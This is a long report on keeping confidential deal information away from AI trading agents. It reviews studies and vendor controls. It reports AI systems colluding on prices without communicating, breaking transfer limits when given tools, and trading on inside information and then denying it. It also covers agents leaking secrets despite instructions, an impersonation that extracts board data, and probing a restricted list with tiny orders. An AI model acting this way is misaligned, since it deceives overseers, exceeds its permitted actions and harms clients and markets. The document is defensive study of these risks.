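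Better wording helps models follow instructions not to use what they know. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, asked models to state their time limit in a short sentence before answering, and then to recall relevant facts from before that date. In one test, they asked Llama 3.3 whether battles and other historical events had ever occurred, while telling it to know nothing from the year of the event onwards, so the correct answer was "no". Across ten time limits, the model answered correctly 72 per cent of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5 per cent with the improved one.

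The models did worse when the forbidden event was only a cause of what the question asked about. Suppose a model must answer as if it were 2019, and the question is how most office staff will work in 2020. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, but the model has to ignore it. On multiple-choice questions of this general kind, the basic instruction worked 50.5 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 64.7 per cent on questions that asked about the forbidden event directly. The improved instruction raised these rates to 66.4 and 74.3 per cent.

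This difference matters for substitutes. An agent may recognise that it must not order the target's shares but not notice that the bid influences its view of a supplier or competitor, because that influence is indirect.

Telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success on the indirect questions to 25.1 per cent. Asai and colleagues suspect that this reasoning brings up forbidden facts. In the Metaculus study, step-by-step reasoning made little difference to forecasts made under the instruction, so its effect seems to depend on the task.

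### Removing the names

If a model cannot ignore what it knows about a company, researchers can try masking, which means hiding the company's identity from the model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of calls in which chief executives discuss their companies' results, then asked GPT-4o which company each transcript came from.

The model identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It named the right company in 66 per cent of calls by large firms, 41 per cent by medium-sized firms and 31 per cent by small ones. One text still mentioned design centres, a retail network and delayed shipments, and the model correctly named both the furniture company, Ethan Allen, and the quarter.

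Masking worked better on short texts. When GPT-4o was given one masked headline at a time, it identified the company in 7.5 per cent of headlines about the largest tenth of companies, compared with the 7.0 per cent it would have got right by always naming the company with the most headlines. But a headline that says only that "a company reported weak demand" is of little use to a forecaster, and the details that make a text informative also tend to identify the company.

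A bank would face the same trade-off if it replaced the target's name in the deal file with a code name. The file would probably be as detailed as an earnings call, and public sources would have given the agent a lot of information about any large company. But GPT-4o may have been trained on the original transcripts, while an agent would not have seen the confidential file before. The rates for earnings calls may therefore overstate how often an agent would recognise a target.

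### A statistical test for remembered outcomes

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a way to detect leaks without reading the model's reasoning. They give a model a company's name and a date, and ask only whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They then add the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down". A total near 1 suggests that the model remembers the outcome, and a total near 0 suggests that it does not.

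In July 2020 the American government announced a $765 million loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients, and the company's shares rose by as much as 318 per cent the next day. Given only Kodak's name and that date, Llama 3.3 put the probability of a rise at 99.99 per cent. A model that predicts a rise from the headline about the loan may therefore be drawing on its training data about what happened.

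The test is whether forecasts are more accurate when this measure of memory is high. Gao and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to judge from headlines whether a company's shares would rise. When its judgement was one step higher, such as positive instead of neutral, the next day's return was 0.21 percentage points higher on average. When the memory measure was one standard deviation higher, that difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. The extra accuracy disappeared in 2024, after the model's training data had ended.

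A bank could adapt this idea by checking whether its agent's trades do better when the agent has a relevant deal file. The bank would need many deals, and as in the bank studies described earlier, the result would not show which trades depended on a file. The test may also miss some memories because it relies on the model to reveal them. In the study by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 could identify 61 per cent of the facts it said it did not know.

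### A secret word in a story

All these studies concern knowledge from training, which developers cannot easily separate from everything else a model has learned. A deal file is part of the text given to the agent, so the bank can remove or replace it. An agent might find such a file easier to set aside than knowledge from training because it can tell exactly which text is off limits, or harder because the text is directly in front of it.

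Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested this second kind of information. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and told it not to mention or hint at the word. They then asked it to write a short story on any topic.

The secret word never appeared in any story, but it often influenced the plot or setting. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase each evening to polish a great lens. A filter for the secret word would have blocked none of the stories. A restricted list likewise fails to stop an agent from trading shares of a company linked to one on the list.

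To measure the influence, the researchers showed a second copy of the model two stories written with different secrets, named one of the secrets, and asked which story it belonged to. Random guessing would be right half the time. Some models tended to pick whichever story came first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

They also tried a stronger instruction, which told the writer to avoid any theme, image or word that someone could associate with the secret. The table shows how often the second copy chose the right story.

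| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

Figures well below 50 per cent are as revealing as those above it. When Opus had to avoid everything connected with "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety miles an hour. The story seemed so unlike "patience" that the guesser usually picked the other option. Reversing the guesses would have made them right 75 per cent of the time for Opus and 91 per cent for GPT-5.4. Only DeepSeek's result was close enough to 50 per cent to be chance.

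Avoidance is therefore a signal here, as it is when an agent stops trading a target's shares.

The instructions did have some effect. When Holtzman and West gave five of the models a word without asking them to keep it secret, the guesser was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time for four of them and 78 per cent of the time for Opus. Telling the models not to reveal the word lowered this rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of the four and by much more for GPT-5.4, but did not change it for Opus. Guessers who had no clues and up to 20 attempts named the exact word for 45 of 210 stories under the ordinary instruction, but for only 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

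### Bigger models and narrower tasks

Larger models leaked more. With Meta's Llama models, the guesser did no better than chance at 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but was right 84 per cent of the time at 70 billion. With Google's Gemma models, its accuracy rose from 59 per cent at 4 billion parameters to about 83 per cent at 12 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models pay more attention to their instructions throughout a long text and can write a wider variety of stories, which gives the secret more chances to influence a choice.

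The effect disappeared when the researchers asked for a short joke. The guesser was right between 46 and 55 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. Opus told the same joke, about why scientists don't trust atoms, for 11 of the 15 secrets, so the joke could not distinguish those secrets from one another. Longer jokes leaked the secret in several models, while essays with a fixed five-paragraph structure leaked it clearly only in Llama 4.

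This suggests that a bank could reduce the influence of a deal file by giving its agent fewer choices. An agent that copies a stock market index has few choices, like the model telling a familiar joke, while one that picks from thousands of shares has many, like the story writer. But nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for trades.

Holtzman and West found that giving the model a decoy word to focus on was another partial remedy. With Llama 4, the guesser's success at identifying the real secret fell to chance, but the guesser identified the decoy 71 per cent of the time. It is hard to see how a bank could use this safely, since a decoy deal might lead the agent to make bad trades.

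There are good reasons not to apply the 79 per cent figure directly to a bank. The secret was almost the only distinctive thing in a very short prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that a longer one might obscure it. Common nouns chosen at random also leaked less than the original words, with the guesser right 60 to 70 per cent of the time for the four models that had leaked most.

Using the secrets also brought the story-writing models no reward. A trading agent would earn more if it used the deal file, so it might rely on the file more heavily than a story-writing model relies on a secret word. But an agent could also fail a swap test without making any money from the bid, if reading the file changed its trades in some random way.

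### Newer models and market forecasts

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) is the nearest thing to a trading test on recent models. It covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received American economic data for a particular month, sometimes with the date and sometimes without, and had to suggest eight ideas about where the market would go. Jia compared how often the models predicted falls for 11 crisis months, such as those after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and for 36 calm months.

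If a model relied only on the data, adding the date should make no difference. But it made all six models from 2026 noticeably more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm ones. It had the same effect on four of the five models from 2025, but on none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect.

Jia then shifted the dates on real data by five and a half years. The pessimism tended to follow the false date. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference in pessimism between crisis and calm months was 45 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by false date than by true date. The model's answers reflected what it had learned about the falsely labeled period, even though the figures came from another time.

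Size does not explain the difference between generations. Two Alibaba models each used about 3 billion parameters at a time, but only the newer one showed a clear effect. Jia could not identify the cause. Jia did not tell the models to ignore what they knew, so the experiment shows how readily newer models use their memories but not whether an instruction would stop them.

The evidence on instructions is more limited for recent models. Qian and colleagues published their results in October 2026, but the newest large model they tested was from 2025. Two members of the team had also worked on the earlier study of economic recall. None of these experiments includes models released in the autumn of 2026. The results give little reason to expect that greater capability alone will solve the problem, although GPT-5.4's unusually strong response to secrecy instructions suggests that training can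 change how a model handles a secret.

Some researchers no longer rely on instructions and test only forecasts of events that have not happened yet. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents estimate 16 American economic indicators every hour until the official figures came out. As a check, they let the agents continue for five days after publication, and the estimates jumped to the published figures. The agents could search the web throughout, so the test was fair only until the figures were published. A bank cannot use this method for a deal file that already exists, but it can try to keep the file away from the agent that trades.

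## Tests of systems denied an input or a channel

Withholding the deal file from the trading agent will not help if the agent can work out the file's contents from other data or reach the same result without them. The forecasting experiments give some reason for optimism, because the models did little better than chance on events they had never read about.

However, the models' training data contained no reports of those outcomes, whereas a live deal leaves traces in a bank's calendars, invoices and emails as well as in the deal file. Lenders face a similar problem when they delete facts the law forbids them to consider.

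### Credit pricing with facts removed

American fair lending law forbids lenders to base loan terms on race, sex, age or marital status. A lender that uses an algorithm can delete these facts from its data. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) tested what deletion achieves, using about 3,000 mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990. The records contain more than 40 variables, including applicants' finances and credit histories.

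The records do not show who later defaulted, so Gillis simulated defaults with a formula fitted to lenders' decisions to approve or reject applications, and scaled the results to match a published default rate. A hypothetical lender then trained an algorithm on 2,000 borrowers and used it to predict default risk for another 2,000.

To test whether deleting a fact hid it, Gillis removed one fact at a time and tried to predict it from the remaining variables. Given one married and one unmarried applicant chosen at random, the prediction would rank the pair correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For one applicant above the area's median age and one below it, the prediction would be right 84 per cent of the time. These results do not depend on the simulated defaults, because the original records include age and marital status. Gillis expects modern lenders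 to predict such facts even more accurately because they have much richer data.

If age affects the risk of default, a lending algorithm trained to predict default will give weight to whatever combination of variables tracks age, even if it never predicts age as a separate step.

Gillis also deleted race and found that the median predicted risk was still lower for white borrowers than for minority borrowers. Deleting the ten variables most closely correlated with race narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the narrowing occurred only because an algorithm with fewer variables makes more similar predictions for everyone.

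Gillis had simulated the defaults without using race, so differences in borrowers' other characteristics were enough to produce this gap, even if the algorithm did not infer anyone's race.

Gillis and Spiess found in *Big Data and Discrimination* that restricting an algorithm's inputs can also increase differences in price. Gillis gives a hypothetical example in which colleges discriminate against minority applicants. The lack of a degree is then weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower than for a white one, but an algorithm without data on race has to give it the same weight for both.

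A lender could instead use only variables approved in advance, much as Yudkowsky proposed for an AI's actions. When Gillis limited the algorithm to a few traditional variables, such as income and debt, its predictions became less accurate. That could harm people with little credit history, because lenders may reject applicants whose risk they cannot judge.

Another method includes the forbidden fact in training, so that the algorithm can separate its effect from those of other variables, and then enters the same value for everyone when the lender sets prices. This assumes that the algorithm estimated those effects correctly. *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (Gillis, 2024) found that the estimates can be unstable when many variables are correlated, and that the differences between models led to meaningfully different outcomes.

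Gillis concludes that before a lender uses an algorithm, regulators should test its decisions on a set of borrowers instead of relying on a list of its inputs. A swap test applies the same idea to an agent's trades.

### Pricing agents that cannot talk to each other

Firms usually have to coordinate to keep prices high, and competition authorities look for evidence that they communicated. One might expect rival firms' pricing agents to compete if they cannot exchange messages.

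Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested pricing algorithms that used Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm learns by trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which they gradually reversed. But they needed a long and costly training period, and a competitor could easily exploit them, so many people doubted that firms would use them.

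Language models do not need this extra training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same kind of market. Two imaginary firms sold similar products for 300 rounds, and a separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's prices. The agents' main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. In each round an agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next round and set a price. The agents had no other way to communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer.

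Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One reminded the agents that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The other repeated that they should not undermine profitability. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the second led to higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the second set of instructions. The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds, with each unit costing $1 to make.

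| | Price | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | $22.29 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | $1.69 | $28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, reminded to protect profitability | $1.79 | $27.19 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.92 | $33.75 |

The researchers' demand formula shows why high prices can last. If both firms charge $1.92 and one cuts its price to $1.65, that firm earns about $41 in that round, while its competitor's profit falls to about $20. If the competitor responds and both prices fall to $1.47, each firm earns only $22.29. Compared with keeping its price at $1.92, the first firm gains about $7 once and then loses about $11 in every round that the low prices last. An agent can work this out, or learn it from experience, without receiving any message.

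To test whether fear of a price war affected the agents, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent's next price was about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, but only weakly. Even with the instructions that produced the higher prices, a 10-cent cut by one firm was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. Fear of retaliation seems to explain part of the higher prices, but perhaps not most of the effect.

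Prices stayed high when demand varied randomly, when the products differed in quality and when the two firms had different instructions. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones had almost no effect on prices, although it should make them less deterred by the threat of a price war.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more in an auction experiment. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have left them with almost no profit. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents reminded that higher bids win more often. A firm could therefore change the outcome without intending to, and a regulator would find nothing about collusion in either set of instructions.

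Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one length of game. They compared the agents' prices with theoretical benchmarks, not with the prices of agents that could exchange messages. The experiment therefore shows that removing messages does not guarantee competition, but it does not show whether removing them has any effect. In an experiment by Andon Labs that Fish and colleagues cite, models that could communicate in other ways did so to collude.

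Coordination can take forms other than high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents played firms choosing how much of several products to make, and they divided up the market.

### Trading algorithms that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found a similar effect in a simulated financial market. In each round, several algorithms receive private information about a new asset's value and trade on it. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a dealer sets the price after seeing the total of all orders.

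Suppose the algorithms learn that an asset trading at $100 is worth $110. If they all buy heavily, the price rises towards $110 and little profit remains. If they all hold back, the price rises less and they earn more in total, but each could earn more in that round by placing a larger order than the others. A cartel would agree to hold back, but these algorithms could not communicate and each pursued only its own profit. They still learned to trade less, and they earned more than competing traders would.

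This happened in two ways. In the first, there was little random trading and many investors ignored news about the asset's value, so the last price was a good guide to how heavily the algorithms had traded. The algorithms learned to trade lightly after a small price movement and heavily after a large one. An algorithm that placed a large order therefore set off a period of heavy trading, which reduced everyone's profits. The algorithms had learned only which order size earned the most after each kind of price movement, not that they faced one another.

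When random trading made prices harder to interpret, this kind of coordination broke down. But in many such markets, the algorithms still kept their orders small because of an error in how they learned. Suppose an algorithm estimates that a large order earns $10 and a small one $9. Random buying then pushes up the price, and a large order loses $5. If the algorithm gives the latest result a weight of 10 per cent, its estimate for large orders falls to $8.50. It switches to small orders and may never place enough large ones to correct the estimate. An estimate that is too high does get corrected, because the algorithm keeps placing that order.

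The first kind of coordination depended on the price as a channel, and obscuring the price stopped it. But this did not restore competition, because algorithms that had each learned to be too cautious did not need a channel.

Dou and colleagues also used Q-learning, so the doubts about long training apply to their results too. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that algorithms without agreement or intent cannot collude. This objection to the word is reasonable and could matter in court, but the traders on the other side lose the benefits of competition either way. The RealPage settlement avoids the problem of intent by forbidding competing landlords to share a demand curve, even one built without confidential data.

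### The same models with and without tools

A bank can also withhold the tools an agent needs to act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two models on requests to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade attempts to get around the limit. Each model received five kinds of request under three conditions: without tools, with a transfer tool that allowed violations, and with a transfer tool that blocked them. There were 50 requests of each kind per model in each condition, for a total of 1,500 tests.

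The models were Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B, with about a tenth as many. When the models had no tools, the researchers could only check whether their written answers broke the rules. They gave the models tools in other tests and counted the forbidden transfers that the models made or attempted.

| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
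|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claiming authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Urgent | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama often broke the rules when it acted through tools, even on ordinary requests, but never in its written answers. A bank that tested such an agent only in conversation would badly underestimate how often it breaks the rules. Mistral showed this difference less consistently, and when a request was urgent it broke the rules equally often with and without tools.

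The two measures are not quite the same, since bad advice and a forbidden transfer are different failures. A model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the absence of such transfers is not evidence of better judgement. Yu and colleagues also designed the requests to pressure the models, and they expect lower rates in ordinary use. Both models are much older and weaker than the agents banks can now buy.

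Yu and colleagues warn that blocking can hide a model's attempts to break a rule. When requests required arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82 per cent of cases with blocking, but completed them in 41 per cent without it. Those rates come from separate conditions, so their difference does not show how many transfers the blocks stopped. A bank should still record the orders its system rejects, because an agent that keeps submitting forbidden orders may also be looking for permitted ones with the same effect.

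Removing the transfer tool prevented all forbidden transfers, but it also prevented legitimate ones. Mistral still gave advice that broke the rules, and a person with access to the accounts could have followed it. Similarly, a bank's agent that cannot place orders may still be able to alert advisers who can.

### When withholding works

In these experiments, withholding an input or a channel failed either because the system could predict the missing information from what remained or because it could produce the outcome without it. A system could predict marital status from an applicant's other details. The pricing agents could coordinate without messages because they saw each other's prices, and the overcautious trading algorithms did not need to coordinate.

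Let x be the contents of the deal file, z everything the agent still receives and a what it does. If the agent never sees the file, x can affect its actions only through z:

P(a | x) = Σ P(a | z) P(z | x)

If the file's contents don't affect the probability of any value of z, then P(z | x) is the same for every x, and so is P(a | x). The agent then satisfies noninterference, however capable it is and however much it would gain from the secret. An instruction not to use the file can't guarantee this, because it relies on the agent obeying it.

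A bank would find this condition hard to meet. Suppose the agent starts with a 2 per cent estimate of the chance that the bank is working on a bid for a certain company. It then sees five independent clues, such as a calendar entry or a lawyer's invoice, each twice as likely to appear if there is a bid. Together they multiply the odds by 32, raising the agent's estimate to about 40 per cent. If the bank removes two of the clues, the estimate still rises to 14 per cent. Removing the most obvious sources reduces the problem without ending it, as in Gillis's simulation, and a more capable agent may notice clues that the bank missed.

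Withholding information works better when the agent needs little of it to do its job. GPT-4o could rarely identify the company from a single masked headline, but it often could from a long transcript. An agent that manages a portfolio mainly needs public data, so a bank can cut it off from internal calendars and email with little effect on its work. This is much harder with an agent that also drafts offer documents, and the bank might need two agents with separate files.

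An agent that knows nothing about the bid might still buy an index fund and profit from the announcement, so withholding the file is not enough to keep a promise to the client that no part of the bank will profit.

### The experiment that would test the bank's rule

Neither these studies nor those of forecasts and secret words gave an agent a deal file, barred it from buying the target's shares and then measured its trades in linked securities. They therefore do not show whether an agent barred from buying one company's shares would buy another's instead.

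A direct test would need to vary both the file and the ban. Suppose the bank repeated the invented swap test, but without the ban on the target's shares. The second row of the table gives the earlier results.

| How often the agent buys the linked share | Real file | Placebo file |
|---|---|---|
| It may buy the target's shares | 45% | 41% |
| It may not buy the target's shares | 62% | 41% |

Without the ban, the file increases purchases of the linked share by only 4 percentage points, because the agent can buy the target itself. With the ban, the increase is 21 points, so the ban causes 17 points of substitution. If the increase were 21 points in both cases, the agent would be using the file to trade the linked share, but not because of the ban.

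The same experiment could compare forbidding with withholding. In a third set of runs, the bank would withhold the deal file but leave the calendar, email and other traces of a real bid. If the agent then bought the linked share in 50 per cent of runs, those traces alone would account for 9 of the 21 points, and withholding the file would remove the other 12.

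## The barriers firms now build for AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents to banks and law firms now publish accounts of how their information barriers work. Most of these accounts cover document controls, such as which files an agent may open and who may see its answers. They include little about what the agent does with a file it may read. The accounts are also sellers' claims, and few outsiders have published tests of the products. Some of the most useful evidence comes from the sellers' own lists of what their barriers do not cover.

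### How an agent differs from an employee

Law firms need barriers, called ethical walls, when their clients' interests conflict. Pereyra, whose company Harvey sells AI agents to law firms, argues that agents make these walls harder to enforce because they choose what to read. A lawyer who opens a restricted file by mistake will usually notice and stop, but an agent processes whatever its search returns. If that includes a restricted file, the wall has been breached even if no lawyer sees the result. Many document systems add to the risk by granting access when they cannot tell whether a user should have it, and recording the event for later review.

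Agents may also keep notes from one matter (a single case or deal) to the next. A lawyer who had worked for one side of a dispute would know to decline work for the other side, but an agent with the same history would use everything in its notes to do the new job well, unless designed not to.

An agent can also serve people on both sides of a barrier. In May 2026, Microsoft previewed Agent 365, a system in which an agent can have its own user account, like an employee. Microsoft describes such an agent's access as "persistent, accumulative". If a banker forwards the agent an email about a bid, it may use that email weeks later to answer a trader's question. Microsoft says the same information barriers apply to these agents as to human users, but acknowledges that anyone who can talk to an agent might receive answers based on everything the agent can access, unless the firm adds other safeguards.

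### Permissions inherited from the user

Most agents today have the access rights of the person who starts them, according to *Are Your Information Barriers AI-Ready?*, an article by iManage, which sells document management software. Microsoft says that Copilot, its assistant for Word, Outlook and other office programs, presents only data that the user could already open.

Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles (2026), in *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data*, describe an imaginary company without this protection. The company connects an agent to its databases and rejects proposed limits on access. A week later, an intern claims to be a board member and asks the agent about acquisition targets, and the agent lists them from the board's minutes. With inherited permissions, the lie would make no difference, because the agent would search with the intern's login and find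 no minutes.

In the takeover example, an agent working for a portfolio manager who knew nothing about the bid could not open the deal file. It could still buy an index fund that held the target, but not because of anything in the file. The design gives no protection when the user can read the file. An agent working for a risk manager above the wall would inherit access to both sides and could use the deal file to set the traders' limits.

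When nobody starts an agent, it is also unclear whose permissions it should inherit. iManage gives the example of an agent that prepares a document for signature whenever someone tags the document as ready. The bank has to decide what such an agent can access, and the easy choice is everything it might need.

Microsoft sells information barriers as a setting that stops chosen groups of employees from communicating or sharing files. Its Channel Agent, which answers questions in a shared chat channel, does not support this setting, and Microsoft warns that the agent might return information that crosses a barrier. The agent checks the permissions of the person who asks a question, but not those of everyone else who can read the answer. Administrators can turn the agent off.

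*Control 1.22*, an unofficial guide for financial firms, notes that Microsoft's barriers do not apply to employees whom nobody has assigned to a group. IDM's *Information Barriers Leave an Email Gap* says the barriers do not necessarily restrict every means of communication.

Smaller gaps could help an agent work out a secret. A firm can label a meeting invitation confidential, but in Copilot the label covers only the text, not the date, time or recipients. The recipients alone could show that the bank's advisers were meeting the target's lawyers. Copilot will not summarise certain protected files, but it can still link to them, and a file's name might include the target's name.

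Other companies' tools can bypass a barrier that otherwise works. iManage reports that some AI products let a user upload walled documents to a shared "vault" and then invite colleagues who are not allowed to see them. The vault does not check the original access list. iManage says it is in the early stages of working on this with the companies that make these tools.

In iManage's survey, 85 per cent of organisations were piloting AI, and 36 per cent of those had already had a data leak or compliance problem. The 36 per cent figure combines leaks with other compliance problems, so it does not measure how often barriers fail. iManage also sells software meant to prevent both.

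### The fault in Copilot's confidential labels

In January 2026, Microsoft discovered that Copilot was summarising emails that customers had labelled confidential. Both the labels and the customers' data protection policies should have prevented this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes Microsoft's notice to customers, which described the emails as being "incorrectly" processed by Copilot. The fault affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes, although a sent reply often contains the message it answers.

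Microsoft said that its access controls had "remained intact" and that it had corrected the fault for business customers worldwide, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. The claim about access controls is probably accurate, because users would normally have permission to read their own sent emails. The barrier between people could therefore hold while the barrier between the emails and the AI system failed.

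The difference matters to a bank that lets its staff read deal emails but wants to keep those emails from an agent that can also trade. An inherited permission would let the agent read them, so the bank would depend entirely on the label to prevent it. The agent could learn of the bid without anyone misusing a password or breaking a rule.

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a security flaw in Copilot that could let hackers extract internal data. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected.

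### A separate agent and memory for each matter

Harvey addresses the problem of memory by tying every agent, document and conversation to one matter. The software copies its boundaries from the systems a law firm already uses to check for conflicts and control access to files. If an agent cannot confirm that a document belongs to its matter, it must skip the document and report the uncertainty. Limiting each agent to one matter is stricter than the Brewer-Nash model, which lets one agent read the files of several companies that do not compete with each other.

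A bank could adopt the same design by using one agent to draft the offer documents and another to manage the portfolio, with separate files and notes. The portfolio agent would then have no memory of the bid, but it might still infer it from a shared calendar, or from a risk limit or alert that the drafting agent had written. Its reports of skipped documents could also reveal the deal, since anyone who read that it had skipped 40 documents about one company would suspect something.

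Separate notes also do not help if the bank has trained both agents on the same confidential emails. Norris and colleagues warn that removing information from a model after training can be difficult, so firms should examine the data beforehand. Michael and colleagues add that a firm has to control which employees can use each model. A research analyst who can question the investment bankers' agent can get around the barrier, even if the analyst's own agent is fully isolated.

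Isolation makes agents less useful, because much of their value comes from building on earlier work. Pereyra accepts that an agent that skips doubtful documents will sometimes produce less complete work. The essay describes Harvey's design but gives no test results, so it is unclear how often the boundaries fail or how much useful work they prevent.

### Written instructions and restricted lists

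A bank that wants one agent to do both jobs has to rely more on telling it what not to do. Michael and colleagues consider an instruction not to trade a company's securities an important control, but they advise firms to consider adding others. They cite an experiment, reported by the BBC in 2023, in which an AI system traded on inside information despite instructions not to, because it judged inaction to be riskier, and then denied it when the researchers questioned it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may be less likely to behave this way. But a model can obey an instruction as written while the secret still influences its other choices, as happened in the secret-word experiments.

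A restricted list does not depend on the agent's obedience, but it leaves open every substitute that nobody has listed, and markets keep producing new ones. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, describes two that worry FINRA, which regulates brokers. Event contracts are yes-or-no bets that cost between $0 and $1, and binary metric options pay $1 if a company's reported figure, such as quarterly revenue, reaches a threshold.

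Suppose an event contract costs 5 cents and pays $1 if the target announces a takeover by the end of the year. The agent could make about $120,000 by buying 126,000 contracts for $6,300, if it could find enough sellers. Making the same gain with call options would cost about $9,200. A program that checks orders against a list of company securities might not recognise the event contract.

FINRA is concerned about employees who trade these contracts on material nonpublic information. Some firms allow their staff to trade only contracts on nonfinancial events, or require them to disclose their accounts. A bank could easily restrict its AI agents to contracts on nonfinancial events too.

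The restricted list also needs protection from the agents. ACA Group's *The AI Insider Problem*, a guide from a compliance consultancy, advises firms to test whether their AI tools can retrieve or infer what is on the list. An agent that could place orders might infer the contents by submitting a tiny order for each of several thousand companies and noting which ones the program rejected.

### Human review and logs

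Agents can produce work much faster than people can check it. Pereyra estimates that a junior lawyer reviews 30 to 50 documents a day, a pace a supervisor can follow, while an agent can process hundreds in minutes. An agent's supervisor sees the result but not every document behind it.

iManage is worried that people in such a process become "rubber stamps". In its example, the signature agent picks up the wrong file and sends it to a lawyer for approval. The lawyer glances at it and misses the mistake, and the wrong document goes to the other side. That error was visible to anyone who read the file carefully, whereas an order for a competitor's shares may look entirely normal.

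Human review can still stop an order that is unusually large or has no stated reason, so an agent using a substitute has to find one that looks normal. The bank could assign the review to someone in its control room who knows about the bid. That reviewer could recognise the connection to the competitor, but would have to examine orders from every portfolio, including many unrelated to the deal.

Logs help a firm establish what happened, though they don't stop anything by themselves. ACA Group wants firms to be able to reconstruct the whole chain after a suspicious trade, including who had the information, which AI tools retrieved it and what they produced. Pereyra makes a similar demand for law firms, which may have to prove to a court that an agent never opened a walled document.

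Current products may not record all of this in one place. Microsoft's audit log records that Copilot ran a search, but omits the user's question and Copilot's answer, which a firm has to get from another tool. The log also does not record when Copilot refers to a meeting's transcript. If the bank's advisers discussed the bid in that meeting, an investigator who relied on the log could wrongly conclude that the agent had seen nothing about it.

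A complete log would be good evidence of what information an agent had, but weaker evidence of what it used. Michael and colleagues suggest "explainable AI", a set of techniques for understanding a model's decisions, to help show that a trade did not depend on restricted information. A bank should be careful with explanations the model writes itself, because models in the forecasting experiments could produce reasoning that showed no sign of forbidden knowledge while still benefiting from it.

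### What regulators have said

FINRA has gone furthest in describing what it expects of agents. It first discussed their risks in a December 2025 report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In the lawyer Deschamps Marquis's summary, those risks included agents acting beyond what the user intended and unintentionally using or disclosing sensitive information. In January 2026, FINRA asked firms how they were approaching the technology.

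FINRA's annual report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests that firms give agents narrow access to systems, keep detailed logs and make clear who can shut an agent down. It also suggests giving agents no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A quarter of FINRA's member firms had told it that they used generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

Keeping agents out of trading systems, which is suggested but not required, would block every substitute in the takeover example that involves placing an order, including buying the index fund. It would not stop an agent from sending alerts to advisers who can trade. It would also rule out the trade execution agents that FINRA says some brokers are exploring, so firms that want those agents will need another form of protection.

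The SEC has said less about agents and MNPI. In October 2026 it announced that it would examine how financial firms use AI, but its stated purpose was to protect the firms from cyberattacks (Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*). Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins to explain the agency's view of AI agents at brokers (Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*).

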